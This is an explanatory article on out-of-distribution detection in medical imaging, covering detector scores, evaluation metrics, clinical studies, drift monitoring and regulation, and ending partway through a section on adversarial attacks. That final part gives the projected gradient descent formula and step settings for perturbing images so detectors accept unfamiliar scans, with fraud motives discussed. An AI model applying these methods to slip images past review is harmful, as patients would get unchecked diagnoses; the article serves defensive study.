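# Out-of-distribution detection in safety-critical systems, and why ensembles and simple score changes do not make it robust to attack

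## How a detector recognises unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection determines whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Inputs from the same source as that data are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution. This matters in medicine because a diagnostic system will encounter diseases, patients and scanners that its training images did not include. For example, a classifier trained on ten skin conditions will eventually receive a photograph of an eleventh, and a detector that flags the photograph lets the system pass the case to a doctor.

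Without a detector, a classifier's errors are hard to notice. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes classifiers that give wrong answers with high confidence, using a medical diagnosis model as an example.

### Why a classifier always gives an answer

A neural classifier with $K$ classes turns an image $x$ into $K$ numbers called logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

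$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and none of them stands for "something else", so the whole probability is split among the known classes whatever the image shows. The classifier picks the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Because of the exponential, a modest lead in the logits is enough for near certainty. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network for classifying handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

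A detector lets the system abstain. It computes a score $S(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. Authors differ on whether a higher score means a more or less familiar input. If it means less familiar, the system answers when $S(x) \le \tau$ and refers the case to a person when $S(x) > \tau$. Designers do not have the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet in future, so they cannot tune $\tau$ on them. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets the threshold using only in-distribution data, so that a high fraction of familiar inputs pass.

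### Near and far

The difficulty of the task depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like. Researchers often use three public image sets to show this. CIFAR-100 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of 100 kinds of animals and objects. CIFAR-10 has the same format and ten other classes, such as aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

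A classifier trained on CIFAR-100 has classes for wolves and foxes but none for dogs, so a CIFAR-10 dog is near OOD: it belongs to an unfamiliar class but looks much like the training images. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) describes such images as superficially similar to the familiar ones and different only in what they depict. A house number from SVHN is far OOD because it differs in both style and content. For the skin classifier, a rash outside its classes, photographed with the usual camera, would be near OOD, and a chest X-ray uploaded by mistake would be far OOD.

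### Three scores

Each of the following scores is post-hoc, which means that an engineer can compute it from a finished classifier without retraining.

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. As an OOD score it is

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x).$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. They did not consider this probability a reliable measure of certainty, because it can be high even on random noise, but a detector only needs it to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

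The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses the logits before the softmax normalises them:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. Large logits make the energy low, and the detector treats low energy as a sign of familiar input. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, points out that softmax discards the absolute size of the logits, while energy keeps it. Suppose one image produces the logits 9, 2 and 1, and another produces 3, −4 and −5. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both images get a confidence of 99.9%, but their energies are about −9 and −3. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real images from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The CIFAR-10 image has a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, and the SVHN image has a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

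They also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of training images because it raises the logit of the correct class. However, the training loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well energy separates familiar from unfamiliar input.

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and looks one step earlier, at the feature vector $z$ that the network computes just before its final layer. From the training data one calculates the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features spread around their class means. The classes share one matrix because most have too few examples to estimate their own. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

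$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \min_k \, (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

A two-dimensional example shows what $\Sigma^{-1}$ does. Class A has its mean at (2, 2) and class B has its mean at (8, 2). The first feature has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated.

- An input at (4, 2) lies 2 units from A along the first feature. Its distance to A is $2^2/4 = 1$ and its distance to B is $4^2/4 = 4$, so its score is 1.
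- An input at (2, 3.5) lies only 1.5 units from A, but along the second feature. Its distance to A is $1.5^2/0.25 = 9$ and its distance to B is $6^2/4 + 9 = 18$, so its score is 9.

With a ruler, the second input is closer to A. It scores nine times higher because familiar inputs hardly vary in that direction. With a threshold of 5, the system would classify the first input and refer the second. (A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, also subtracts the distance from $z$ to the training data as a whole.)

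### Measuring a detector

Researchers mainly use two metrics to evaluate detectors. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ID input. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

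Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten inputs:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Five OOD | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Pairing each of the five OOD inputs with each of the five ID inputs gives 25 pairs. The OOD input has the higher score in all but two, where the OOD scores of 5 and 6 are below the ID score of 7. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, it must accept all of them, so the threshold is 7. Two of the five OOD inputs, with scores of 5 and 6, fall below it, so the FPR95 is 40%.

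One unusual familiar input caused both errors. If it had scored 4.5 instead of 7, the AUROC would have risen by 8 points to 100% and the FPR95 would have fallen by 40 points to zero. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 depends on the few hardest familiar inputs, so a detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at its operating threshold.

FPR95 can improve while AUROC gets worse. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and SVHN as the unfamiliar set, Liu and colleagues found that replacing the softmax score with an energy score improved FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but lowered AUROC from 91.89% to 90.96%. Averaged over their six unfamiliar sets, FPR95 fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, while AUROC rose by only about one point.

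An AUROC below 50% is worse than guessing, because the detector usually rates unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. Negating every score in the table, for example, gives an AUROC of 2/25, or 8%. The scores still carry information about which inputs are unfamiliar, but a system that trusts them will accept the wrong cases. Values this low are rare on ordinary images but common under adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the pixels chosen to mislead the detector.

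Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) trained an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier and used its confidence as the score in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. The AUROC was 77.7% against CIFAR-10 and 81.9% against SVHN. An earlier CIFAR-100 network, from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), reached 71.8% and 71.0%, with an FPR95 of about 86% on both. With plain confidence as the score, SVHN's house numbers were hardly easier to detect than CIFAR-10 images, though one would expect them to be much easier.

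### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that, for the large family of networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, confidence must fail as a sign of unfamiliar input if the input is extreme enough. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks are piecewise linear, which means that their input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

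Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back later. Since there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on each logit has the form

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns a growing lead into certainty. With two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the confidence is 88% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 50$. In the limit it is 1, for almost every direction $x$. The proof needs only that no two classes have identical weights in the region, a condition that Hein and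 colleagues consider very weak. A sensible classifier would do the opposite and drift towards $1/K$, an equal share for every class, where it has seen no data.

Dividing the logits by a temperature only slows the rise in confidence. The energy score also fails: if the largest slope is positive, the energy falls without limit, and the input eventually scores as more familiar than any training image. The Mahalanobis distance works better in this thought experiment. The features of a ReLU network also grow in proportion to $\alpha$ (unless they stay constant along the line), so the distance grows with $\alpha^2$ and the score rises as it should.

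Pixel values have a lower and an upper limit, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested the idea anyway by scaling up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, both networks still gave over 95% confidence to more than 99% of the resulting images.

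The theorem covers extreme inputs, not near OOD. It also does not cover transformers, a newer type of network whose layers are not piecewise linear. It does show that a network is not guaranteed to have low confidence wherever it has no data.

### Detection on unaltered images today

Detection on the standard near-OOD test has improved a great deal, mostly because the networks improved. Fort used a large vision transformer, pre-trained on a large general image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar input, plain softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 94.28% and the Mahalanobis distance reached 97.98%. The human benchmark on this task is about 96%. The softmax result is well above the 77.7% that Meinke and colleagues measured with a much smaller network, which suggests that better features improved detection more than any change of score did.

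Much of the recent work uses text as well as images. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys detectors based on CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and matching captions close together in one vector space. Such a detector compares an image with the names of the known classes and abstains if none of them fits well. Some versions also supply names of things outside the known set, so that an unfamiliar image can match one of those instead. These extra names are useful when one can guess what will turn up, but less useful for a disease that nobody has described.

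No single score has worked best everywhere. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of one network design, ResNet-50, each trained in a different way on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They ran every detector on every version, against eight sets of unfamiliar images. How unfamiliar the images were (near, far or more extreme) explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The choice of detector alone explained 7%, and how it was paired with a training recipe explained another 21%.

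The effect is easiest to see in two detectors on the same task, distinguishing ImageNet photographs from iNaturalist pictures of plants and animals. One detector uses the largest logit to measure familiarity. The other, ReAct, clips unusually strong activations in the network before scoring the input. MixUp and CutMix are training methods that blend images or paste parts of one into another, and TorchVision 2 is a modern training recipe that combines both with other techniques.

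| Training recipe | Accuracy on ImageNet | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

As accuracy rises down the table, detection gets worse. ReAct is far ahead at the top of the table and behind at the bottom. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the newer recipes compressing the features until the activation pattern that ReAct relies on has largely gone. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because they tuned the detectors' settings on held-out data. The table shows a severe case, however. Across all the models and detectors, AUROC fell only slightly as accuracy rose above its original level.

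In their data, softmax confidence was also poor at separating OOD images from misclassified ID images, with an AUROC of only 67.70%, compared with 90.72% for correctly classified ID images. Much of what it measures is how hard an image is to classify. That may be tolerable in a clinic, since a doctor should probably see the difficult cases too, but a referral does not show whether the case was new or merely hard.

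Detectors that use distances between feature vectors, or statistics from many layers, were more reliable across training recipes, and a smaller check on four vision transformers gave similar results. Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using such detectors for models with heavily customised training or testing the detector on the specific model. A hospital that replaces its classifier with a more accurate one would have to repeat that test, even if it keeps the same detector.

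## What a missed unfamiliar case costs in medical diagnosis

When a detector misses an unfamiliar case, the doctor receives the classifier's answer with no sign that the case was unfamiliar. Several studies on real medical data have measured how badly models do on unfamiliar cases and how many of those cases a detector would have caught.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar cases

Pathologists can identify many tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA that differs between tumour types. A classifier that uses this pattern can identify only the types in its reference collection. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, gathered 33 clinical samples from outside the training data, all of which a classifier in clinical use had got wrong. For 14 of them, the classifier's confidence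 was above the clinical threshold of 0.9, so a laboratory that accepted every answer above the threshold would have reported wrong diagnoses for those 14 samples. Because the researchers chose samples on which the classifier had failed, 14 in 33 is not an estimate of how often a new tumour type gets a high-confidence answer.

A classifier can even be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. Its mean confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar image "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. The features of the robotic instruments lay close to the grasper class, and the classifier seems to have used that label for anything that fitted no other class. Detectors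 based on confidence or logits had an average AUROC of 33.7% on these images, far worse than guessing.

Good average results can hide this kind of weakness. In *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection*, Raisuddin, Vaattovaara and colleagues (2021) trained a system on 1,946 wrist examinations from a Finnish hospital. In 207 ordinary test cases, it ranked fractured wrists above healthy ones with an AUROC of 99%. In another 105 cases, where doctors had needed a CT scan to settle the diagnosis, the AUROC was 84% and the system found only 12 of the 20 fractures. The AUROC for both groups together was still 97%.

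Raisuddin and colleagues then checked whether an ensemble could recognise the difficult group. They trained nine networks from different random starting points and used the disagreement between their predictions as the OOD score. This score separated the CT cases from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 62% (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%). Smaller ensembles did no better. Unlike the main system, these networks were not pre-trained on photographs, which may have weakened them.

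Another possible explanation is that the cases were hard rather than unfamiliar. Two radiologists read the same X-rays, and each found only 8 of the 20 fractures, some of which were not visible. The images came from the same hospital and showed the same bones as the training data, so an OOD detector had little basis for flagging them. Such patients need a CT scan either way, but a better OOD score might not help to find them.

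### How many unfamiliar cases detectors catch

Rare skin conditions are a clearer test, because none of the classifier's possible answers is correct. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used 14,427 cases that medical assistants had photographed at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. It treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as familiar and another 199, some with a single case, as unfamiliar. Each unfamiliar condition is rare, but together they account for about a fifth of cases.

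Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 72.1% on this task, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 68.1%. Guha Roy and colleagues suspect that the Mahalanobis distance did worse because some classes had too few cases to estimate how 512 features vary.

Training the classifier on some of the rare conditions improved on both scores. The training set had 68 rare conditions and the test set had 65 different ones, so the test conditions were still new to the classifier. The classifier had one extra output for each rare training condition, and the OOD score was the sum of these outputs' probabilities. A second loss term penalised it for confusing common conditions with rare ones as a group. The AUROC rose to 79.4%. It was 73.1% with only 17 rare conditions in training and was still rising at 68, so a larger collection of rare cases would probably help.

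Averaging five such networks raised the AUROC to 81.6%. Guha Roy and colleagues then chose a mixed ensemble of five from 40 networks that differed in pre-training and training loss, and it reached 83.0%. Even this ensemble scored a random rare case as more familiar than a random common case 17% of the time.

Most hospitals buy a finished model and cannot retrain it, so post-hoc detectors matter more to them. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 such detectors on 14 medical datasets, grouped around three classifiers. The first distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes in microscope images, the second is the instrument classifier described above, and the third distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The near-OOD images included cells from other cancers, other surgical instruments, and scans of brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives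 averages over the three classifiers for six of the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC, near OOD | FPR95, near OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 96.14% | 11.97% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 78.61% | 51.29% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 63.88% | 79.88% |
| ReAct | 58.67% | 81.79% |
| Softmax confidence | 53.19% | 91.71% |
| Energy | 48.81% | 92.33% |

The 96% in the top row is probably too optimistic for a new disease on the usual machine, which is when a doctor most needs a warning. That detector combines distances from all the intermediate layers, and its designers tune the weights on examples that include OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that it mostly responds to differences in equipment. It separated one group of cells almost perfectly when the cancer, the species, the scanner and the laboratory had all changed. It did much worse on a cancer whose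 images, according to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, came from the same institute, scanner and staining procedure as the training images.

The relative Mahalanobis distance was almost 15 points worse than the plain one. For the brain scans alone, the gap was more than 24 points, 71.69% against 96.15%. The ranking is different on ordinary photographs, where detectors based on logits or probabilities do better than those based on features. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which keeps the features of each class close together. This may partly explain the difference, but it does not fit the skin study, where softmax confidence did better than the Mahalanobis distance.

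In the methylation study, a different detector performed best. For each tumour class, Alom and colleagues computed the main direction of its training samples' features, and they scored a new sample by how poorly it lined up with these directions. The AUROC was 97.6% on the clinical samples and also 97.6% in a larger test, with sarcomas (tumours of bone and soft tissue) as the familiar types and brain tumours as the unfamiliar ones. The paper gives two different AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance in that larger test, 60.7% in the text and 91.0% in a table, so the size of the improvement over that method is unclear. As with ordinary photographs, no single detector is best on all medical data.

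### When unfamiliar input actually does harm

An unfamiliar scan is only dangerous if the model handles it badly. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) measured how much unfamiliar scans damage a model's output and how well detectors can prevent that damage. Segmentation means outlining a structure in a scan. The usual measure of its quality is the Dice score, which is 1 for perfect overlap with an expert's outline and 0 for none.

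A network trained to outline lung nodules in chest CT scans had a Dice score of 0.50 on familiar scans and 0.18 on scans from other machines with other settings. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar scans, the best detector accepted 73% of the scans from other machines, and an ensemble of five networks accepted 90%. Both would therefore have let through most of the scans on which the network performed poorly.

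Their second network outlined a tumour of the hearing nerve in brain MRI scans, and the result was almost the reverse. Its Dice score fell only from 0.92 to 0.89 on scans from other machines, yet several detectors rejected every one of these scans. The detectors correctly identified the scans as unfamiliar, but a hospital that relied on them would have sent doctors 105 scans that the model could have handled. Vasiliuk and colleagues raise the same problem for healthy brains, on which the model often correctly outlines nothing.

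They also built a deliberately simple method to compare with the existing ones. It counts how many points in a scan have each level of brightness, compresses these counts, and measures how far they are from those of the most similar training scan. It uses no neural network and no information about where anything is in the image. Averaged over 13 tests, its FPR95 was 25%, against 31% for the best existing method. Many of the test scans evidently differed from the training data in overall brightness, which often changes with a new scanner or a different body part. A small, unusual tumour would hardly affect the counts, so this result is no reason to trust the method to detect new diseases.

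Detectors do better when the input is clearly the wrong kind. In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) tried to detect side-view chest X-rays in a system meant for frontal views. They trained a generator, a network that produces artificial images, on frontal X-rays only. For each new X-ray, the method searches for the closest image the generator can make and applies a statistical test to the difference. The best of five settings caught 95% of the side views and raised no false alarms. The other four were between 82.5% and 94% accurate, and a basic edge detector reached 83%, so the method is worth the extra effort only if a hospital tunes it well.

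Rejecting unfamiliar scans is also easier to justify when it takes little time. A robot that injects drugs into the retina must measure how far its needle is from the tissue, and a sensor in the needle takes about 700 scans a second. Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*, corrupted up to 90% of the scans in a simulation with data from pig eyes. When a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance removed the most unfamiliar scans, the average error in the needle's estimated distance from the tissue stayed almost constant. Removing scans based on the uncertainty of the model that estimates this distance gave worse results than removing none. The simulation made the task easier for the detectors, since they always rejected exactly as many scans as the researchers had corrupted. The robot can discard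 a bad scan and wait a few milliseconds for the next, whereas each scan rejected in a clinic takes up a doctor's time.

### A thousand scans a day

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans a day through a diagnostic model and 20 of them are unfamiliar. Its detector flags 5% of the familiar scans and misses 35% of the unfamiliar ones. (These figures are invented, though a miss rate of 35% would be better than most detectors achieved on the CT scans above.)

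| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Unfamiliar | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 938 | 1,000 |

Doctors review 62 flagged scans instead of all 1,000. Of those flags, 13 (21%) are correct and 49 are false alarms. With so many false alarms, staff may start to dismiss flags without checking them carefully, and the real miss rate will then be higher than the detector's. The detector also misses 7 patients a day, who get an automatic diagnosis from a model that was not trained on their condition.

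The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common unfamiliar cases are. They made up about a fifth of the skin data. With 200 unfamiliar scans in 1,000 and the same error rates, the detector would flag 40 familiar and 130 unfamiliar scans, so 76% of the flags would be right. But it would miss 70 unfamiliar cases instead of 7. A hospital that judges its detector by the share of correct flags could therefore conclude that it works best where it misses the most cases.

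A worse detector would miss more cases. The five-network ensemble of Vasiliuk and colleagues accepted 68% of unfamiliar CT scans on average, and at that rate about 14 of the 20 unfamiliar cases would go undetected.

These figures assume that nobody tampers with the scans. If someone can alter the 20 unfamiliar scans so that the detector classifies them as familiar, the misses can rise from 7 towards 20. If all 20 were missed, staff would see 49 flags, all false, instead of 62. The daily number of flags varies by about 7 in either direction by chance, so a drop of 13 on a single day would not look very strange. An attacker who alters only one patient's scan would change the count by at most one, too little for staff to notice.

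### Monitoring the stream of scans

A hospital can also watch for gradual change, such as a new scanner or a new group of patients. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with control charts, which factory engineers use to notice when a machine starts to drift. The work comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and university colleagues, but it is a research proposal and not FDA guidance.

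For single images, the scheme compares the features of each new image with the average features of the training images. It flags the image if the result is more than three standard deviations from the usual value. In a system for adult chest X-rays, it caught 98.4% of images of other kinds, such as CT slices and X-rays of bones, and accepted 99.1% of the chest X-rays. It did worse with children's chest X-rays, catching 85.4% of them and accepting 85.1% of the adult images. In the hospital with 980 familiar scans a day, wrongly flagging the other 14.9% would mean 146 false alarms a day.

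For the daily stream, Zamzmi and colleagues use a cumulative sum. Let $x_i$ be the average OOD score on day $i$ and $\mu_0$ its normal value. The chart starts at $S_0 = 0$ and follows the rule

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu_0 - k),$$

where $k$ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. It raises an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a limit $h$. Common choices are half a standard deviation for $k$ and four standard deviations for $h$.

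For example, let the normal score be 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so that $k = 1$ and $h = 8$. If the daily average moves to 13 and stays there, the sum grows by 2 each day and passes the limit on the fifth day. A simple chart with a limit of three standard deviations would never raise an alarm, because 13 is below its limit of 16.

The researchers simulated 60 days with 100 CT slices a day. Up to 1% of the slices showed the body from the wrong direction in the first month, and 3% to 5% did in the second. The cumulative sum raised an alarm two days after the change. The simple chart took until day 34, and most later days stayed within its limits. In a similar simulation with chest X-rays, the cumulative sum reacted on the first day of the change, but it also gave some false alarms before the change when the new images were children's X-rays. An alarm does not identify the cause, so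 someone still has to find out whether the patients, the scanner or the software changed.

The scheme would catch many accidents, but it offers little protection against the attack in the previous example, because the cumulative sum rises when scans become less familiar and the attacker makes them look more familiar.

### Who would alter a medical image

In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues presented CT-GAN, a program that adds lung cancers to CT scans or removes them. They also intercepted and changed scans on the network of a working hospital, which had agreed to the test. Clinicians missed the changes more than 90% of the time, according to *Leveraging Vision Attention Transformers for Detection of Artificially Synthesized Dermoscopic Lesion Deepfakes*. Others can reuse the program's published code. *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection via a two-stage cascade framework*, a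 study of how to recognise such fakes, trained the program from that code and produced 3,540 altered scans, about half with an added cancer and half with one removed.

CT-GAN changes what a scan shows, so it deceives doctors as well as software. An attack on an OOD detector instead leaves the image looking the same to a person, and the attacker benefits because the detector no longer refers it to a doctor.

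Money is the most obvious motive for altering medical images. The deepfake study lists insurance fraud and fabricated research among the possible reasons. If an insurer pays automatically when its model confirms a diagnosis and sends unfamiliar images to a human reviewer, a dishonest clinic would want its images to avoid the reviewer. If a drug trial uses a model to check whether patients qualify, a sponsor that is short of patients or wants a particular result would benefit from doubtful scans passing without review. A criminal on a hospital network might also alter scans to harm a particular patient or extort money from the hospital.

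Attackers are more likely to have a motive than the access they need. The strongest attacks require the model's internal weights, and in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has the model and data of a specific hospital. They reviewed 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers and found that only five tested an attacker with less knowledge. One of the best-known results, a 100% success rate against a classifier for collapsed lungs (Finlayson and colleagues, 2019), came from a single model. When Ghamizi and colleagues tested seven models on three datasets, robustness varied widely and some models resisted attack.

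Their point is fair for an outsider who targets one hospital's private model, but it is weaker for commercial software sold to many hospitals. Many people have the chance to study that software, and a dishonest clinic may be one of the customers. Even without the weights, the clinic can submit altered images and see which ones the system flags.

### Signed images or tougher detectors

One could argue that this effort is misplaced, because the evidence on tampering above comes from researchers' demonstrations, not crimes, and a hospital can stop most tampering with ordinary security. Strict access control keeps strangers off the network, and digital signatures protect the images. The scanner computes a short code from the image and a secret key, and the diagnostic system checks the code before it reads the image. The check fails if anyone has changed even one pixel since the scan, however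 clever the attack, and no OOD detector can offer that protection.

The argument seems right for a criminal on a hospital network, and a hospital without signatures should probably introduce them before it worries about robust detectors. But a signature only proves that the image has not changed since someone signed it. In the insurance example, the dishonest clinic owns the scanner and the key, so it can alter the image before signing it. Photographs that patients take of their own skin usually have no trusted signature. Hospitals also resize and compress images for good reasons, and each change breaks the signature unless a trusted system signs the result again.

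The other reply is that worst-case tests are useful even if no attacker exists. If a change too small to see makes a detector classify an unfamiliar scan as familiar, the detector's output depends on details that have nothing to do with the disease, and a software update or a new scanner may disturb the same details by accident. The CT results of Vasiliuk and colleagues show that new machines do defeat detectors in practice. But an attacker searches for the most harmful change, while the changes a new scanner introduces are not chosen to cause harm, and ordinary image noise is a much milder test. A detector that fails under attack may therefore work well for years in a hospital where nobody attacks it. The worst-case result is a reason to test the detector on more machines and patients, but it does not predict how often the detector will fail.

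### What regulators ask

The European Union's AI Act classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, which would include unfamiliar scans that reach them by accident. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind manufacturers of medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028.

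Since 29 March 2023, US law has required manufacturers to show the FDA, in new submissions for connected medical devices, how they will find and fix security weaknesses. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices also lists model evasion, in which someone modifies an input to mislead the model, among the threats that manufacturers should address. FDA guidance is not legally binding. Neither Article 15 nor the draft guidance sets a minimum AUROC or a perturbation size that a detector must withstand, so manufacturers and the bodies that assess them must decide how hard to test.

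## How a small change to an image reverses the verdict

Researchers test a detector against tampering by attacking it themselves. They set a budget ε, the most that any pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1, and search within it for the change that moves the OOD score furthest in the wrong direction. Common budgets are 1/255 and 8/255, which are one and eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) shows photographs before and after an attack of 8/255, and the pairs look alike. The same change might be easier to see on a CT scan, because radiologists often narrow the brightness range on screen to bring out faint contrasts.

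### Following the gradient

For each pixel, the attacker needs to know whether brightening it raises or lowers the OOD score. The software that trains neural networks can compute this for all pixels at once as the gradient of the score, $\nabla_x S(x)$, a list with one number per pixel value. A positive number means brightening the pixel makes the image look less familiar.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses only the signs of these numbers. Mirzaei and Mathis (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, give one formula for attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images. With the projection written out, it is

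$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \, s \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t))\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The factor $s$ is +1 if the attacker wants to make a familiar image look unfamiliar, and −1 to make an unfamiliar image look familiar. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to a distance of ε. It also keeps all pixels between 0 and 1.

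Azizmalayeri and Mirzaei both set the step size to 2.5 times the budget divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 8/255 and 10 steps, each step moves a pixel by 2/255. A pixel that starts at 0.500 and rises at every step reaches 0.531 after four steps. The fifth would take it to 0.539, which exceeds the budget, so the projection sets it back to 0.531. If the gradient then changes sign, the five remaining steps can lower the pixel to 0.492, below its original value. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and may repeat the attack from several of these points. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step the size of the full budget.

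Fort repeated small sign steps without a projection and then measured how much each image had changed. On a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance as the score, the score for a photograph of a crab, which belongs to a familiar class, rose from about 1,000 to about 2,800, a typical score for unfamiliar images. The score for an aeroplane from the unfamiliar set fell from about 2,800 to about 600. Fort's larger tests took 30 steps of 0.0003, so no pixel could change by more than 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

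The attacker can also optimise a related quantity that is easier to work with than the score itself. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked detectors based on softmax confidence by pushing the class probabilities of familiar images towards equal values and those of unfamiliar images towards a single class. With a budget of only 1/255 and ten steps, this reduced the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 detector from 91.6% to 10.3%, averaged over six unfamiliar sets.

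### Two directions, three tests

In a hospital, the more dangerous attack makes an unfamiliar scan look familiar, because no doctor then sees the case. The reverse attack sends a doctor a scan that the model could have handled. Reviewing one such scan takes only a few minutes, but someone who alters hundreds could overwhelm the reviewers, and the hospital might respond by loosening the threshold or switching the detector off.

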